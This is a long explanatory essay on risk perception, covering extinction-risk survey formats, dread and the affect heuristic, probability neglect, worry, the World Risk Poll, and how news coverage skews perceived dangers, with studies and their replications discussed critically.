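People may have given higher first answers because they were asked for a percentage. They usually see percentages in things like elections and weather forecasts, where most of the numbers lie between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely may write 1% or 5%. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the tournament, recalls an interview with Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission. Khan said she was optimistic about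 whether AI would cause human extinction, then put the chance at about 15%. If the survey respondents used percentages as loosely, 1 in 15 million may be closer to what they believed.

But the examples may have lowered the second answers. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest example, several people chose the lowest probability on the new list. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these people might have a poor grasp of small probabilities, or might just have wanted to say that the risk was very low. Copying an example can't fully explain the original result, because at least half of the respondents gave extinction a lower probability than a newborn's chance of becoming president.

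The "1 in X" format can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may take 1 in 700 for a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the larger number. Some respondents may have made the same mistake by writing a large X to express a large risk, although the examples should have made this less likely.

A third possibility is that most respondents had no probability in mind. They may have believed only that extinction was very unlikely, and relied on the question to suggest a number. In that case, neither 5% nor 1 in 15 million would be what the public believes. This explanation seems the most plausible, given how much the answers changed and how readily some people chose the lowest number offered.

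The survey can't show whether the new format or the examples lowered people's estimates, because the Forecasting Research Institute introduced both at the same time. A commenter on the institute's announcement proposed showing one group the rare examples as percentages and another group more common examples in the "1 in X" format. If the examples are responsible, only the first group should give very low estimates.

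Examples can also make estimates more accurate. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than 1 in a million, but changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger said the answer was about 1 in 50,000. This is only one anecdote, but researchers can test question formats in the same way on rare events whose frequency they know. They can't do this for human extinction, so the lower of the survey's two answers is not necessarily the better one.

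At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the exercise with experts or superforecasters. They may have firmer views and more practice with probabilities, but the wording of a question can still affect experts' answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) asked AI specialists to forecast AI progress in two logically equivalent ways. Some gave the year by which an event would have a certain probability, and others gave the probability that it would happen by a certain year. The two versions produced different forecasts on every prediction question.

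### Evidence that people overestimate a rare risk

People overestimate most rare things, so a survey showing that they overestimate a rare danger is not, by itself, evidence of fear or of distorted news. The size of the overestimate may also be due to the format of the question. Asking the question in a second format can reveal this, as it did for diabetes and extinction.

The estimate also depends on which average is used. People can't answer below zero, so errors about a very rare event are mostly too high, and a few large ones can raise the mean considerably. If nine people say 0% and one says 50%, the mean is 5% and the median is zero. The gap can be wide even among specialists. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. The median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI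 Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Better evidence comes from comparing two dangers that are about equally rare, using the same people and the same format. At the time of the 1978 study, tornadoes killed about 90 Americans a year and lightning killed about 107. Students who were told the death toll from motor vehicle accidents estimated 688 deaths from tornadoes and 128 from lightning. Those who were told the toll from electrocution estimated 463 deaths from tornadoes and 64 from lightning. The flattening of estimates can't explain why both groups put tornadoes so far above lightning, so these students did have an exaggerated idea of how often tornadoes kill.

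## Dread, worry and insensitivity to probability

Students and League of Women Voters members rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities, even though they knew that reactors killed very few people in an ordinary year. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein therefore looked for what else people consider when they judge risk.

### Nine qualities and two factors

For *Rating the Risks*, each group also rated the 30 activities on nine qualities. Three were about the people at risk: whether they take the risk voluntarily, how well they understand it and how much control they have. The other six were about the hazard: how new it is, how well science understands it, how soon it does harm, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, how likely a mishap is to be fatal, and whether people can think about it calmly or dread it.

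Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. X-rays also expose people to radiation, but all the groups rated them as more familiar, more voluntary and less dreaded. Slovic and colleagues suggested that people associate reactors, but not X-rays, with nuclear weapons.

The table shows how four groups ranked some of the activities, with 1 as the riskiest. The Active Club was an organisation of business and professional people.

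| Activity | League members | Students | Active Club | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Non-nuclear electric power | 18 | 19 | 19 | 9 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |

Lay people and experts agreed about the risk of cars. The Active Club ranked nuclear power eighth, closer to the League's ranking than to the experts'.

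Many of the nine qualities went together. People tended to rate voluntary risks as well known and controllable too, for example. Factor analysis replaces overlapping ratings like these with a few scores. The researchers worked out how strongly each pair of qualities was correlated across the 30 activities, then looked for weighted sums that captured most of the differences between activities:

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉

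Each z is an activity's rating on one quality, relative to the average activity, and each w is the weight of that quality. Two such scores were enough to represent all nine qualities, and they were similar in every group.

The usual names for the two factors come from a larger study of 81 hazards and 18 qualities, which Slovic summarised in *Perception of Risk* (1987). The first factor, dread, is high for hazards that seem uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and when the people who bear the risk are not the ones who benefit. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that seem new, invisible, poorly understood and slow to do harm. Reactor accidents scored high on both, while microwave ovens were unfamiliar but not dreaded. Dread better predicted how risky people thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

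In *Rating the Risks*, dread, deadliness and people's estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the students' and League members' risk ratings almost perfectly. None of the nine qualities predicted the experts' ratings, though only 15 experts took part.

"Almost perfectly" describes group averages, in which individual differences cancel out. Sjöberg, who had found that worry and perceived risk were only weakly related, later argued that these qualities explain only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings. People who say they dread something can be expected to call it risky too, and the correlation can't show which judgement comes first. The factors describe well which hazards alarm the public, but they don't show whether that alarm is a mistake, since some of these qualities, such as consent and fairness, may be worth caring about.

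### The affect heuristic

Slovic and others proposed that people often judge a hazard by whether they feel good or bad about it, a shortcut they called the affect heuristic. Risky technologies often have large benefits, because nobody would put up with them otherwise. But people tend to think that risky things have small benefits and beneficial things carry little risk, as they would if both judgements came from the same feeling.

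Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) tested this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. They gave people a short text that described either the risks or the benefits of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low. People who read that the benefits were high tended to judge the risks as lower, although the text had not mentioned risks. People who read that the risks were high judged the benefits as lower. The original correlation between the two judgements was −0.74, with a wide margin of error (−0.92 to −0.30).

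Efendic (2021), in *Risky therefore not beneficial*, repeated the experiment in two larger studies and again found a strong negative relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit for all three technologies. However, reading about low benefits did not make people think the risks were higher.

The finding is better supported than the explanation that feelings produced it. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* describes the result as "consistent with" an effect of feelings, but the experiment changed what people read and did not directly change how they felt. Someone who reads that a technology is very useful might infer, without any change in feeling, that engineers have had good reason to make it safe.

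### Probability neglect

If people judge a danger by how it makes them feel, its probability may not matter much to them. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this probability neglect.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of losing $20, or of receiving a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were:

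| What people would pay to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
| An electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the chance was 99 times as high, people would pay 18 times as much to avoid losing the money but less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. Once a shock was possible, its probability made little difference, though presumably nobody would pay to avoid a shock that could not happen.

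In another experiment in the same paper, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. Only 35% chose the kiss when they were certain to get their choice, but 70% did when they had a 1% chance of getting it. This suggests that the low odds reduced the appeal of the money more than that of the kiss.

FORRT, which catalogues replications, lists one attempt to repeat this research, and it failed. Of the 7,218 participants, 51% chose the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was unlikely, a small difference in the opposite direction from the original result. The replication did not include the shock experiment, so it casts doubt on the theory but does not show that the shock result was wrong.

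The shock result also has a less emotional explanation. People can work out that a 1% chance of losing $20 costs 20 cents on average, but a shock has no price to multiply by 1%. McGraw, Shafir and Todorov (2010), in *Valuing Money and Things*, found that people are less sensitive to probability when the outcome is not money, which suggests that strong feelings may not be necessary for the effect. However, later experiments compared the side effects of medicines with sums of money that the same people had said were equally bad. People often made different choices about the side effects than about the money, and paid less attention to the probabilities.

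People seem to respond too little to the probability of outcomes such as pain, illness and death. It is still unclear how much of this is due to emotion.

### Road deaths after September 2001

People can die when dread leads them to choose a more dangerous alternative. After terrorists crashed four airliners in the United States on 11 September 2001, Americans flew less and some drove instead. *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (Gigerenzer, 2004) compared fatal crashes in the last three months of 2001 with those in the same months of the previous five years and estimated that about 350 extra people had died on the roads. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) extended the period to a year and estimated about 1,500 extra deaths, roughly six times the number of victims aboard the four planes.

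Sivak and Flannagan calculated in *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003) that attacks on that scale would have had to happen about once a month for flying to be as dangerous as driving the same distance. Fear of flying was still not obviously foolish in 2001, because travellers could not know whether more hijackings would follow.

Later studies mostly agree that road deaths rose but disagree about how much and why. Blalock, Kadiyali and Simon (2009), in *Driving Fatalities after 9/11*, allowed for weather, trends and other influences. They estimated 327 extra deaths a month in late 2001, nearly three times Gigerenzer's first figure, and possibly 2,300 in all.

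If people were driving instead of flying, the extra deaths should have been mainly on long-distance highways. But a second paper by Sivak and Flannagan (2004) found that the increase was largest on local roads. *Driving under the Influence (of Stress)* (Su, Tran and colleagues, 2009) found that fatal crashes increased in the Northeast, close to the attacks, without a matching increase in driving. More of the drivers in those crashes had citations for alcohol or drugs, so some people may have died because stress made them or others drive badly.

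Gaissmaier and Gigerenzer (2012) responded with a state-by-state analysis, *9/11, Act II*. Driving had increased most in states where it was easiest, those with more highways and more cars per person, and fatal crashes had increased more in states where driving had increased more. That supports the original explanation, at least in part. But some travellers may have driven to avoid the new security queues rather than because they feared terrorism, and people don't always switch to driving after an attack. After bombs killed 191 people on trains in Madrid in 2004, Spaniards took fewer trains, but López-Rousseau (2005) found no increase in driving or road deaths.

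The United States therefore probably had hundreds of extra deaths. A total of 1,500 is a reasonable estimate, but it is unreliable as a count of people who died because they dreaded flying.

### How worry starts and continues

Dread is a reaction to a particular hazard, while worry is a train of thought that can go on for months. Worry often begins when a news report, a symptom or a friend's bad luck reminds a person of a threat and prompts a "what if" question. Each answer can suggest another question, so someone who starts with "what if the war spreads?" may soon be wondering how to get the children out of the city.

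Thinking ahead like this is useful if it ends in a plan. It is harder to stop when the person can do nothing about the event, or wants to be certain that it won't happen. Psychologists call the latter intolerance of uncertainty, which means finding it unacceptable that something bad might happen, however small the chance. Statistics do little to reassure such a person, because cutting a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 still leaves the event possible.

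Most evidence on intolerance of uncertainty comes from questionnaires, which can't show whether it causes worry. In *Experimental Manipulation of Intolerance of Uncertainty*, Ladouceur, Gosselin and Dugas (2000) tried to change it in 42 people playing roulette. They made the uncertainty seem less acceptable to one group than to the other, and the first group worried more. But the study was small, and worrying during a game of roulette is different from worrying for years about nuclear war.

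Worry can also continue because it seems to work. LaFreniere and Newman (2020), in *Exposing Worry's Deceit*, asked 29 people with generalised anxiety disorder to write down their worries for ten days, then tracked for a month which of their predictions came true. About 91% did not. A person who worries and then finds that nothing happened may credit the worrying, or feel relieved and move on to the next worry. Checking predictions this way is part of a treatment for anxiety, but it suits worries about exams and medical tests better than worries about the next world war, because a month without a world war is almost no evidence about the coming decades.

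Worry can increase even if a person's estimate of the probability stays the same. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argue in *Risk as Feelings* that people's emotional reactions to a risk often differ from their considered judgement of it, because feelings depend heavily on how vividly people can picture an outcome and how soon it might happen. In experiments where people waited for a possible electric shock, their bodies reacted more strongly if they expected a stronger shock, but the probability of the shock made little difference unless it was zero.

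For example, someone might think nuclear war has a 1% chance of happening each year but have only a vague idea of what it would be like. If a documentary then showed them images of burning streets, they would worry more, even if they still put the chance at 1%.

### Worry and harm in the World Risk Poll

The World Risk Poll lets researchers compare worry with reported harm in most of the world. It began in 2019 and runs every two years as part of the Gallup World Poll, according to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *World Risk Poll 2026 Methodology* (2026). The previous edition, *What the world worries about* (2024), drew on nearly 147,000 interviews.

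For four hazards related to weather and air, these were the shares of people in 2025 who worried about harm and who reported harm in the past two years:

| Hazard | Worried | Harmed | Worried people per person harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Droughts, heatwaves and similar | 71% | 19% | 3.7 |
| Floods, storms and similar | 68% | 17% | 4.0 |
| The air people breathe | 52% | 12% | 4.3 |
| Wildfires | 56% | 8% | 7.0 |

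People could reasonably worry about wildfires more than their frequency suggests, because a wildfire can destroy a home in an afternoon. The low level of worry about air pollution is harder to justify. Lloyd's Register Foundation cites an estimate that air pollution contributed to nearly 8 million deaths in 2023, yet 47% of people said they did not worry about it at all. Air pollution is often invisible and can take decades to kill, so people may not recognise the harm it does to them.

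Worry follows experience to some extent. It tends to be higher in countries where people report more harm. Leeds University Business School's *Feeling threatened, feeling ready and being ready* (2026) found a consistent link between bad experiences of weather and perceived weather risk. In the western United States, where fires are common, 83% of people worried about wildfires, compared with 25% in the Midwest.

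But people in Somalia, India, China, Comoros, the Philippines and Chad worried less than people in most other countries, even though these six had some of the highest levels of reported harm. Getting used to danger might explain this, and people's answers about wildfires hint at it. Among people with no experience of harm from wildfires, 23% were very worried, compared with 60% of those whom a fire had harmed. But among those who had been harmed and also knew other victims, the share was only 42%.

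Lloyd's Register Foundation suggests that a hazard may begin to seem normal when a whole community suffers from it. That is plausible, but the poll compared different people at one time and did not track whether anyone got used to fires. People who had been harmed and knew other victims may have lived in different countries from those who knew none, or faced more urgent problems. They were also nearly as likely to be at least somewhat worried (87%) as people who had been harmed but knew no other victims (90%).

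Across countries, worry about air pollution also seems to have little to do with how dirty the air is. In the countries with the dirtiest air, where fine particles were at least seven times the World Health Organization's guideline, a median of 8% of people reported harm and 44% worried. In countries at two to three times the guideline, the medians were 5% and 51%. The foundation concludes that people in the most polluted countries worry least, but its chart also includes a less polluted group in which only 42% worried.

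Low worry can also be accurate. Only 33% of people in Oman and 44% in Saudi Arabia worried about droughts and heatwaves, although both countries are among the hottest in the world. Many people there have air conditioning and drink desalinated seawater, so droughts and heatwaves may threaten them less than they would a farmer in a cooler country.

Whether the gap between worry and reported harm is larger in low-income or high-income countries depends on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. In low-income countries, 60% of workers worried about harm at work and 16% reported it, a difference of 44 percentage points and a ratio of just under four to one. In high-income countries, the figures were 35% and 7%, a difference of 28 points and a ratio of five to one.

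### Does one worry push out another?

According to the "finite pool of worry" hypothesis, people have a limited capacity for worry, so when they worry more about one danger, they worry less about others. If this is right, a new crisis could lead the public to neglect older dangers that are just as serious as before.

The Covid-19 pandemic was a good test because it gave almost everyone something new to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents still considered it a bigger threat than Covid. Surveying the same people before and during the pandemic gives much better evidence than comparing two different samples, but the study covered only one country and one older worry, which may have been unusually well established.

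Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with surveys and Twitter posts in *Examining Evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry and Finite Pool of Attention Hypotheses*. People who became more worried about Covid also tended to become more worried about climate change. But as people paid more attention to Covid, they paid less to climate change. People can talk less about a danger and still say they are worried about it when asked.

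The World Risk Poll also gives little support to the idea of a fixed pool of worry. In 2025, for the first time, at least half of the world's adults worried about each everyday hazard in the survey, and Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Global concern about climate change reaches record high* reports that concern about climate change peaked in the same edition. In high-income countries, workers who were very worried about harm from mental health problems had nearly four times the odds of worrying about harm at work as those with no such worry. Some people seem to worry more about everything. But one worry could still displace another within the same person, and only surveys that follow the same people over time can test for this.

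Surveys that ask people to name a single greatest risk can make worries seem to compete. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that only 7% of people in the poll's pandemic edition named Covid as the greatest risk in their daily lives. Someone who named Covid could not also name road accidents, even if both worried them equally.

Risks compete for priority because time and money are limited. In a 2026 survey of 1,300 people across 155 countries, the United Nations found that the perceived importance of new pandemics and other biological risks had fallen more than for any other risk, while concern about artificial intelligence had risen sharply. The chance of a pandemic had not necessarily fallen. People seem to stop paying attention to old dangers, and perhaps stop prioritizing them, more readily than they stop worrying about them.

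### A million deaths and one

Feelings also respond weakly to the number of victims. Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguish valuing something by calculation, where the amount matters throughout, from valuing it by feeling, where the amount matters much less. In one experiment, people said how much they would donate to save either one panda or four. When a dot stood for each panda, people offered about twice as much for four as for one. When they saw pictures instead, they offered about the same for either.

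In an often-cited survey from the early 1990s, Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much they would pay to prevent migratory birds from dying in oil ponds. The average was $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. Each person saw only one number and had no easy way to tell whether it was large, which may partly explain why the averages barely differed despite a hundredfold difference in the number of birds. The survey also described even the largest number as only about 2% of the bird population, so people who thought in percentages would have seen little difference.

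Proportions also influence judgements about saving lives. In *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life* (1997), Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues found that people thought aid that would save 4,500 refugees was more worthwhile if the camp held 11,000 people than if it held 250,000.

A simple way to describe this insensitivity is to suppose that the felt badness of N deaths grows more slowly than N. If it grows with the square root of N, for example, 100 times as many deaths feel only ten times as bad. The size of this effect surely varies, but even a rough version matters a great deal for very large dangers:

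| | Certain loss of 100,000 lives | 1% chance of losing 1 billion lives |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of deaths | 100,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Felt badness (probability × √N) | 316 | 316 |

The two dangers feel equally bad, although the second would kill 100 times as many people on average. This calculation assumes that people treat the probability correctly. If they also respond too little to probability, they may overrate the second danger, so the two errors can partly cancel out.

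People can dread catastrophes and still be insensitive to how many people would die, because dread seems to depend on whether a hazard could kill many people at once. A hazard that could kill 10,000 people already meets that condition, so one that could kill a billion may not feel much worse.

The evidence is mixed for a related and well-known claim, that people give more to help one named person than to help a statistical group. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave more after reading about a single hungry girl than after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the study with about 1,000 people and did not find the effect. Insensitivity to numbers doesn't depend on this effect, since people can fail to distinguish between thousands and millions of victims without caring more about a single victim.

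## What the news selects and how it frames danger

Journalists report only some of the world's disasters and deaths. They choose partly by how many people an event kills, but also by how sudden, new and violent it is, how near it is to their audience, and whether they have pictures. In a sample of disasters from 1968 to 2002, evening news on the American television networks covered about a third of the earthquakes and 9% of the floods, so it reported more earthquakes than floods even though floods were three times as common.

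### How many deaths it takes

Those figures come from Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, who checked 5,212 natural disasters against an archive of the evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and CNN. The earthquakes killed about nine times as many people as the floods on average, which is a good reason to cover them more. The researchers therefore estimated how likely the networks were to cover disasters of different types that had killed and affected equally many people, in the same country and at the same time. In simplified form, their model is

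chance of coverage = 0.06 × ln(deaths) + effect of disaster type + other influences

where ln is the natural logarithm. Ten times as many deaths raise the chance of coverage by about 14 percentage points. With equal deaths, a volcanic eruption has a 64-point advantage over a food shortage, so the food shortage needs about 4.6 tenfold increases in deaths to catch up, or roughly 39,000 times as many deaths.

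| Type of disaster | Share the networks covered | Deaths needed for the same chance of coverage as one volcano death |
|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 |
| Fire | 14% | 12 |
| Storm | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 |

The last figure is the most famous and the least reliable. The sample had only 38 food shortages, and the networks covered about one of them. If the estimated effect for food shortages were off by one standard error (10 points), the figure would be about 7,500 or 200,000. The paper's introduction also gives the figure as 40,000 deaths in a drought rather than a food shortage, which contradicts the paper's detailed results. The broad contrast between sudden and slow disasters is more reliable than any single number. Eisensee and Strömberg quote Andrew Natsios, then head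 of the US aid agency, who observed that famines offer fewer spectacular events to report than earthquakes do.

Coverage also depended on where a disaster happened. To have the same chance of coverage as a disaster in Europe, a similar disaster needed 3 times as many deaths in South or Central America, 43 times as many in Asia, 45 times as many in Africa and 91 times as many in the Pacific.

Luck also affected which disasters the networks covered. In May 1999 a storm killed 278 people in India on the day that a student near Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. The networks covered the shooting extensively and ignored the storm. A year earlier, when there was less other news, they had covered an Indian storm that killed 250.

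*Social and Genetic Ties Drive Skewed Cross-Border Media Coverage of Disasters* (Fetzer and Garg, 2025) found a similar pattern in 135 million articles from 123 countries. In the three days after an earthquake, foreign outlets published 7.4% more articles about the affected country. The increase was 2.1% after wildfires and 1.3% after storms, and there was no reliable increase after floods, droughts or extreme temperatures. The three-day window probably understates coverage of droughts, which have no clear first day, but that can't explain the result for floods.

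What counts as near depends on the audience. Fetzer and Garg's model predicts that in Germany, a storm killing 100 people in Bangladesh would get about as much extra coverage as one killing 43 in Italy, while in India, a storm killing 45 in Bangladesh would get as much as one killing 100 in Italy. These storms are hypothetical, and the model explains only about 19% of the variation in coverage, but coverage of the Iraq war also varied with nearness. *Reporting Iraqi civilian fatalities in a time of war* compared newspapers from 2003 to 2008, when at least 20 Iraqis died for each member of the American-led coalition. Almost all the American papers ran far more articles on coalition deaths. Three of the four Middle Eastern papers and the one British paper did the opposite.

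### Shares of deaths and shares of articles

For causes of death within one country, a simpler measure is the over-representation ratio:

over-representation ratio = share of coverage / share of deaths

Our World in Data's *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) compared deaths from 15 causes in the United States in 2023 with coverage of those causes by the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the Fox News website. Cancer accounted for 27% of the deaths but 4.1% of the *New York Times* articles. The newspaper gave cancer about 15% of the coverage it would have had in proportion to deaths.

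Heart disease and cancer together caused 56% of the deaths and received 7% of the coverage, while homicide and terrorism received more than half. The three outlets differ in their politics but covered much the same causes.

An older, separate dataset covers 1999 to 2016. According to Nieman Lab (2019), it began as a project by Owen Shen, a student in San Diego, who used the archives of the *New York Times* and the *Guardian*. Ritchie calculated ratios from it in an earlier article, also called *Does the news reflect what we die from?*

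| Cause of death | Ratio, 1999–2016 (*New York Times* and *Guardian*) | Ratio, 2023 (*New York Times*) |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | almost 4,000 | over 18,000 |
| Homicide | 31 | 43 |
| Cancer | about 1/2 | about 1/6.5 |
| Heart disease | about 1/10 | about 1/10 |

The two columns don't show a trend, because the researchers searched different archives in different ways. For the 2023 figures, the team ignored articles that mentioned a cause only once (Acisu, 2025, methodology of *Does the news reflect what we die from?*). This rule cut the share for cancer, which often appears in a single line of an obituary. The datasets are easy to mix up. An announcement by Media Cloud, the archive that supplied the newer articles, gives a terrorism figure that seems to come from the older data (*Does the News Reflect What We die from?*, 2025).

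The terrorism ratio is also very unstable, because terrorists killed only 16 people in the United States in 2023, or 0.0007% of the deaths in the study. Ara's *What do we die of?* (2025) puts terrorism's share of the *New York Times* coverage at 18%, which would make the ratio about 26,000. The published ratio is lower, at 18,240, probably because it uses a share of deaths rounded up to 0.001%. With 3,000 deaths, as in 2001, the same coverage would have given a ratio of about 140.

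Acisu notes that the search picked up articles about terrorism in any country, but the deaths are American only. The search terms for homicide included "killing", "execution" and "assault", so some of those articles were probably about foreign wars or attacks that killed nobody. The true ratios for American deaths from terrorism and homicide must therefore be lower, perhaps much lower. But the team also compared coverage with deaths worldwide and still found a mismatch, with almost no articles about malaria or tuberculosis. A check of more than 200 American news sources gave results similar to those from the original three.

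In *Death in the news*, Isch counted articles per death for 14 risks in major American news outlets from 1999 to 2020. There was one article for every 323 deaths from heart disease, one for every three homicides, and 36 for every death from terrorism. A terrorism death therefore drew about 11,600 times as many articles as a death from heart disease. Outlets did write more about a risk when it was killing more people, but changes in deaths explained only about 2% of the changes in coverage.

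The pattern is less clear when deaths are grouped by what led to them, such as smoking instead of lung cancer. *Actual Causes of Death in Relation to Media, Policy, and Funding Attention* (Pilar, Eyler and colleagues, 2020) found essentially no relationship between deaths and coverage, with a rank correlation of −0.02. Tobacco caused nearly 16% of American deaths and got the least coverage. Poor diet, which is neither sudden nor violent, got the most, so journalists do write about slow dangers, at least when they have advice to give.

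### The market for bad news

One explanation for these choices is negativity bias, people's tendency to pay more attention and give more weight to bad information than to equally strong good information. If readers prefer bad news, publishers who supply it will attract more readers, even if those publishers would rather print other stories.

The best evidence on whether negative headlines attract more readers comes from Upworthy, a website known for its viral headlines. Its editors wrote several headlines for each story, showed them to random groups of visitors and counted the clicks. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues analysed 12,448 of these experiments from 2013 to 2015, with nearly 54,000 headlines, in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023). In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word was associated with 2.3% more clicks and each positive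 word with 1.0% fewer.

An extra negative word in a headline has a small effect. People clicked on 1.39% of the headlines they saw, so the extra word would raise the rate to about 1.42%, or three more clicks for every 10,000 views. A reader would never notice the difference, but an editor who tests headlines all day and keeps those with the most clicks might slowly come to favor negative ones.

The experiments also give little support to the idea that fear attracts readers. Words linked to sadness increased clicks, but words linked to fear reduced them, and anger had no clear effect. Upworthy presented itself as a positive outlet, so its readers may not have been typical. The website assigned headlines at random, but its editors chose the wording, so headlines with more negative words may also have differed in other ways that made people click. The researchers could adjust for only a few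 of these differences, such as length and complexity.

For *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news*, Soroka, Fournier and Nir (2019) showed television news stories to 1,156 people in 17 countries while measuring their heart rates and skin conductance, which rises with sweat and is a sign of arousal. On average, people reacted more strongly to negative stories. The effect on skin conductance was small, at about 0.04 standard deviations for each standard deviation of negativity.

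The negativity bias appears on average, but the University of Michigan's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that it differed greatly between individuals and was not statistically significant in every country. The researchers concluded that there is also a large audience for positive news.

Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir*, repeated the skin test on 97 people in the Netherlands with four of the original videos, including one about a fire that destroyed a Peruvian town and one about gorillas released into the wild. The estimated effect was less than half the original size (0.019) and not statistically significant, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect as large as the first. Negative stories made people frown more and feel worse, but people said they felt more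 aroused by the positive stories.

Neither laboratory study let people choose what to watch, so a strong reaction to a story about a famine doesn't show that viewers want more such stories. People's own searches suggest somewhat different interests. In Ritchie's data, cancer made up 37% of Google searches about causes of death but only 13–14% of newspaper coverage, and searches overall matched the share of deaths from each cause better than coverage did. Heart disease made up only 2–3% of both searches and coverage.

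News coverage may also be growing more negative. *How should we approach negative news in the media?* reports that anger, fear, disgust and sadness appear to have become more common in news content and headlines, and that neutral news is now scarce. Competition for clicks could cause this, but so could worse events or a change in which outlets researchers include. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* argues that this greater sharing gives journalists a reason to write more negative articles.

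### Single cases and trends

After choosing a story, editors decide how to present it. They can use an episodic frame, which shows a danger through a single case, such as one murder, or a thematic frame, which shows the trend or the background, such as the murder rate over 20 years.

Accurate reports of individual events can still leave readers unaware that a risk has fallen. Suppose a city had 100 murders last year and 80 this year, and the local paper reported every one. Readers would have seen about two murder stories a week last year and three every two weeks this year. Few would notice the difference, and the paper could not run stories about the 20 people who would have died at last year's rate, because no one can identify them.

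Health reporters also rely on individual cases. *It Takes Two to Tango*, a study of how Israeli television covered Covid vaccination, notes that researchers consider personal stories a cornerstone of health coverage. A story about one patient can help readers recognise a symptom, but it doesn't show how common the disease is.

Framing also includes tone and the choice of remedies. Isch examined about 100 articles on each of the 14 risks. Those on homicide, terrorism and other sensational risks were more negative in tone and often discussed laws and policies. Those on chronic diseases were more neutral and mostly recommended changes in personal behaviour, such as exercise. Some of the difference in tone is unavoidable, since it is hard to describe a murder in neutral words. The difference in remedies is harder to justify, because governments can do a great deal about chronic disease, for example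 by taxing tobacco. A reader of these articles could easily conclude that diabetes, unlike terrorism, is a problem for the individual to solve.

### Counts, rates and percentages

A death toll means little without the number of people who were exposed to the danger. Suppose a country's population grows from 50 million to 60 million while its yearly murders rise from 500 to 540. A newspaper could truthfully run the headline "Murders up 8%", even though each person's risk has fallen from 1 to 0.9 in 100,000.

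Another denominator that readers seldom see is the population of the area a news outlet covers. Our World in Data points out that people now get news from a much larger area than they used to. A kind of accident that kills one person in a million each year happens about once a decade in a town of 100,000 people. In a country of 335 million, it happens almost every day, and a national outlet could report each case. If it did, a reader who switched from the town paper to the national outlet would hear of such accidents thousands of times as often while facing the same risk.

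Percentages can mislead as well, because a change in risk has two sizes:

absolute change = new risk − old risk

relative change = (new risk − old risk) / old risk

For a rare danger, the relative change can be large while the absolute change is tiny. At the American death rates of the 1970s, twice as many tornado deaths would have meant one more death a year for every 2 million people. A 5% rise in deaths from heart disease would have meant 360 more. "Tornado deaths double" is still the better headline. Similarly, the Upworthy result sounds more impressive as "2.3% more clicks" than as "0.03 percentage points".

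### "Unlikely" and the worst case

Reports about the future often use words such as "unlikely" instead of numbers, and people tend to attach those words to extreme outcomes. Juanchich and Sirota, in *How much will the sea level rise?*, showed people a range of projected sea-level rises and asked them to complete sentences such as "It is unlikely that the sea level will rise … inches". In 59% of the predictions that used words, people chose an extreme value. Their beliefs about climate change did not predict who chose extreme values.

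People use "unlikely" for outcomes that are less probable than the word suggests. In earlier research that Juanchich and Sirota describe, people completed an "unlikely" sentence with a value that had never occurred in the data, then said it had a 20% chance of happening. Similarly, "possible" usually suggests a chance of about 50%, but people used it for outcomes that had occurred 10% of the time.

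The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, has tried to fix the meaning of words for probability. In its reports, "unlikely" means a probability of up to 33%, and "exceptionally unlikely" means up to 1%. If a journalist tries to reassure readers by calling the worst of 100 projections "unlikely", they may mistake a 1% chance for a 20% one.

Adding a number to the word helped a little. People then chose extreme values less often for low and medium probabilities, but they still tended to overestimate how likely their chosen value was. The participants were not journalists or climate scientists, who may choose their words more carefully.

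### When "news is about the unusual" is a good defence

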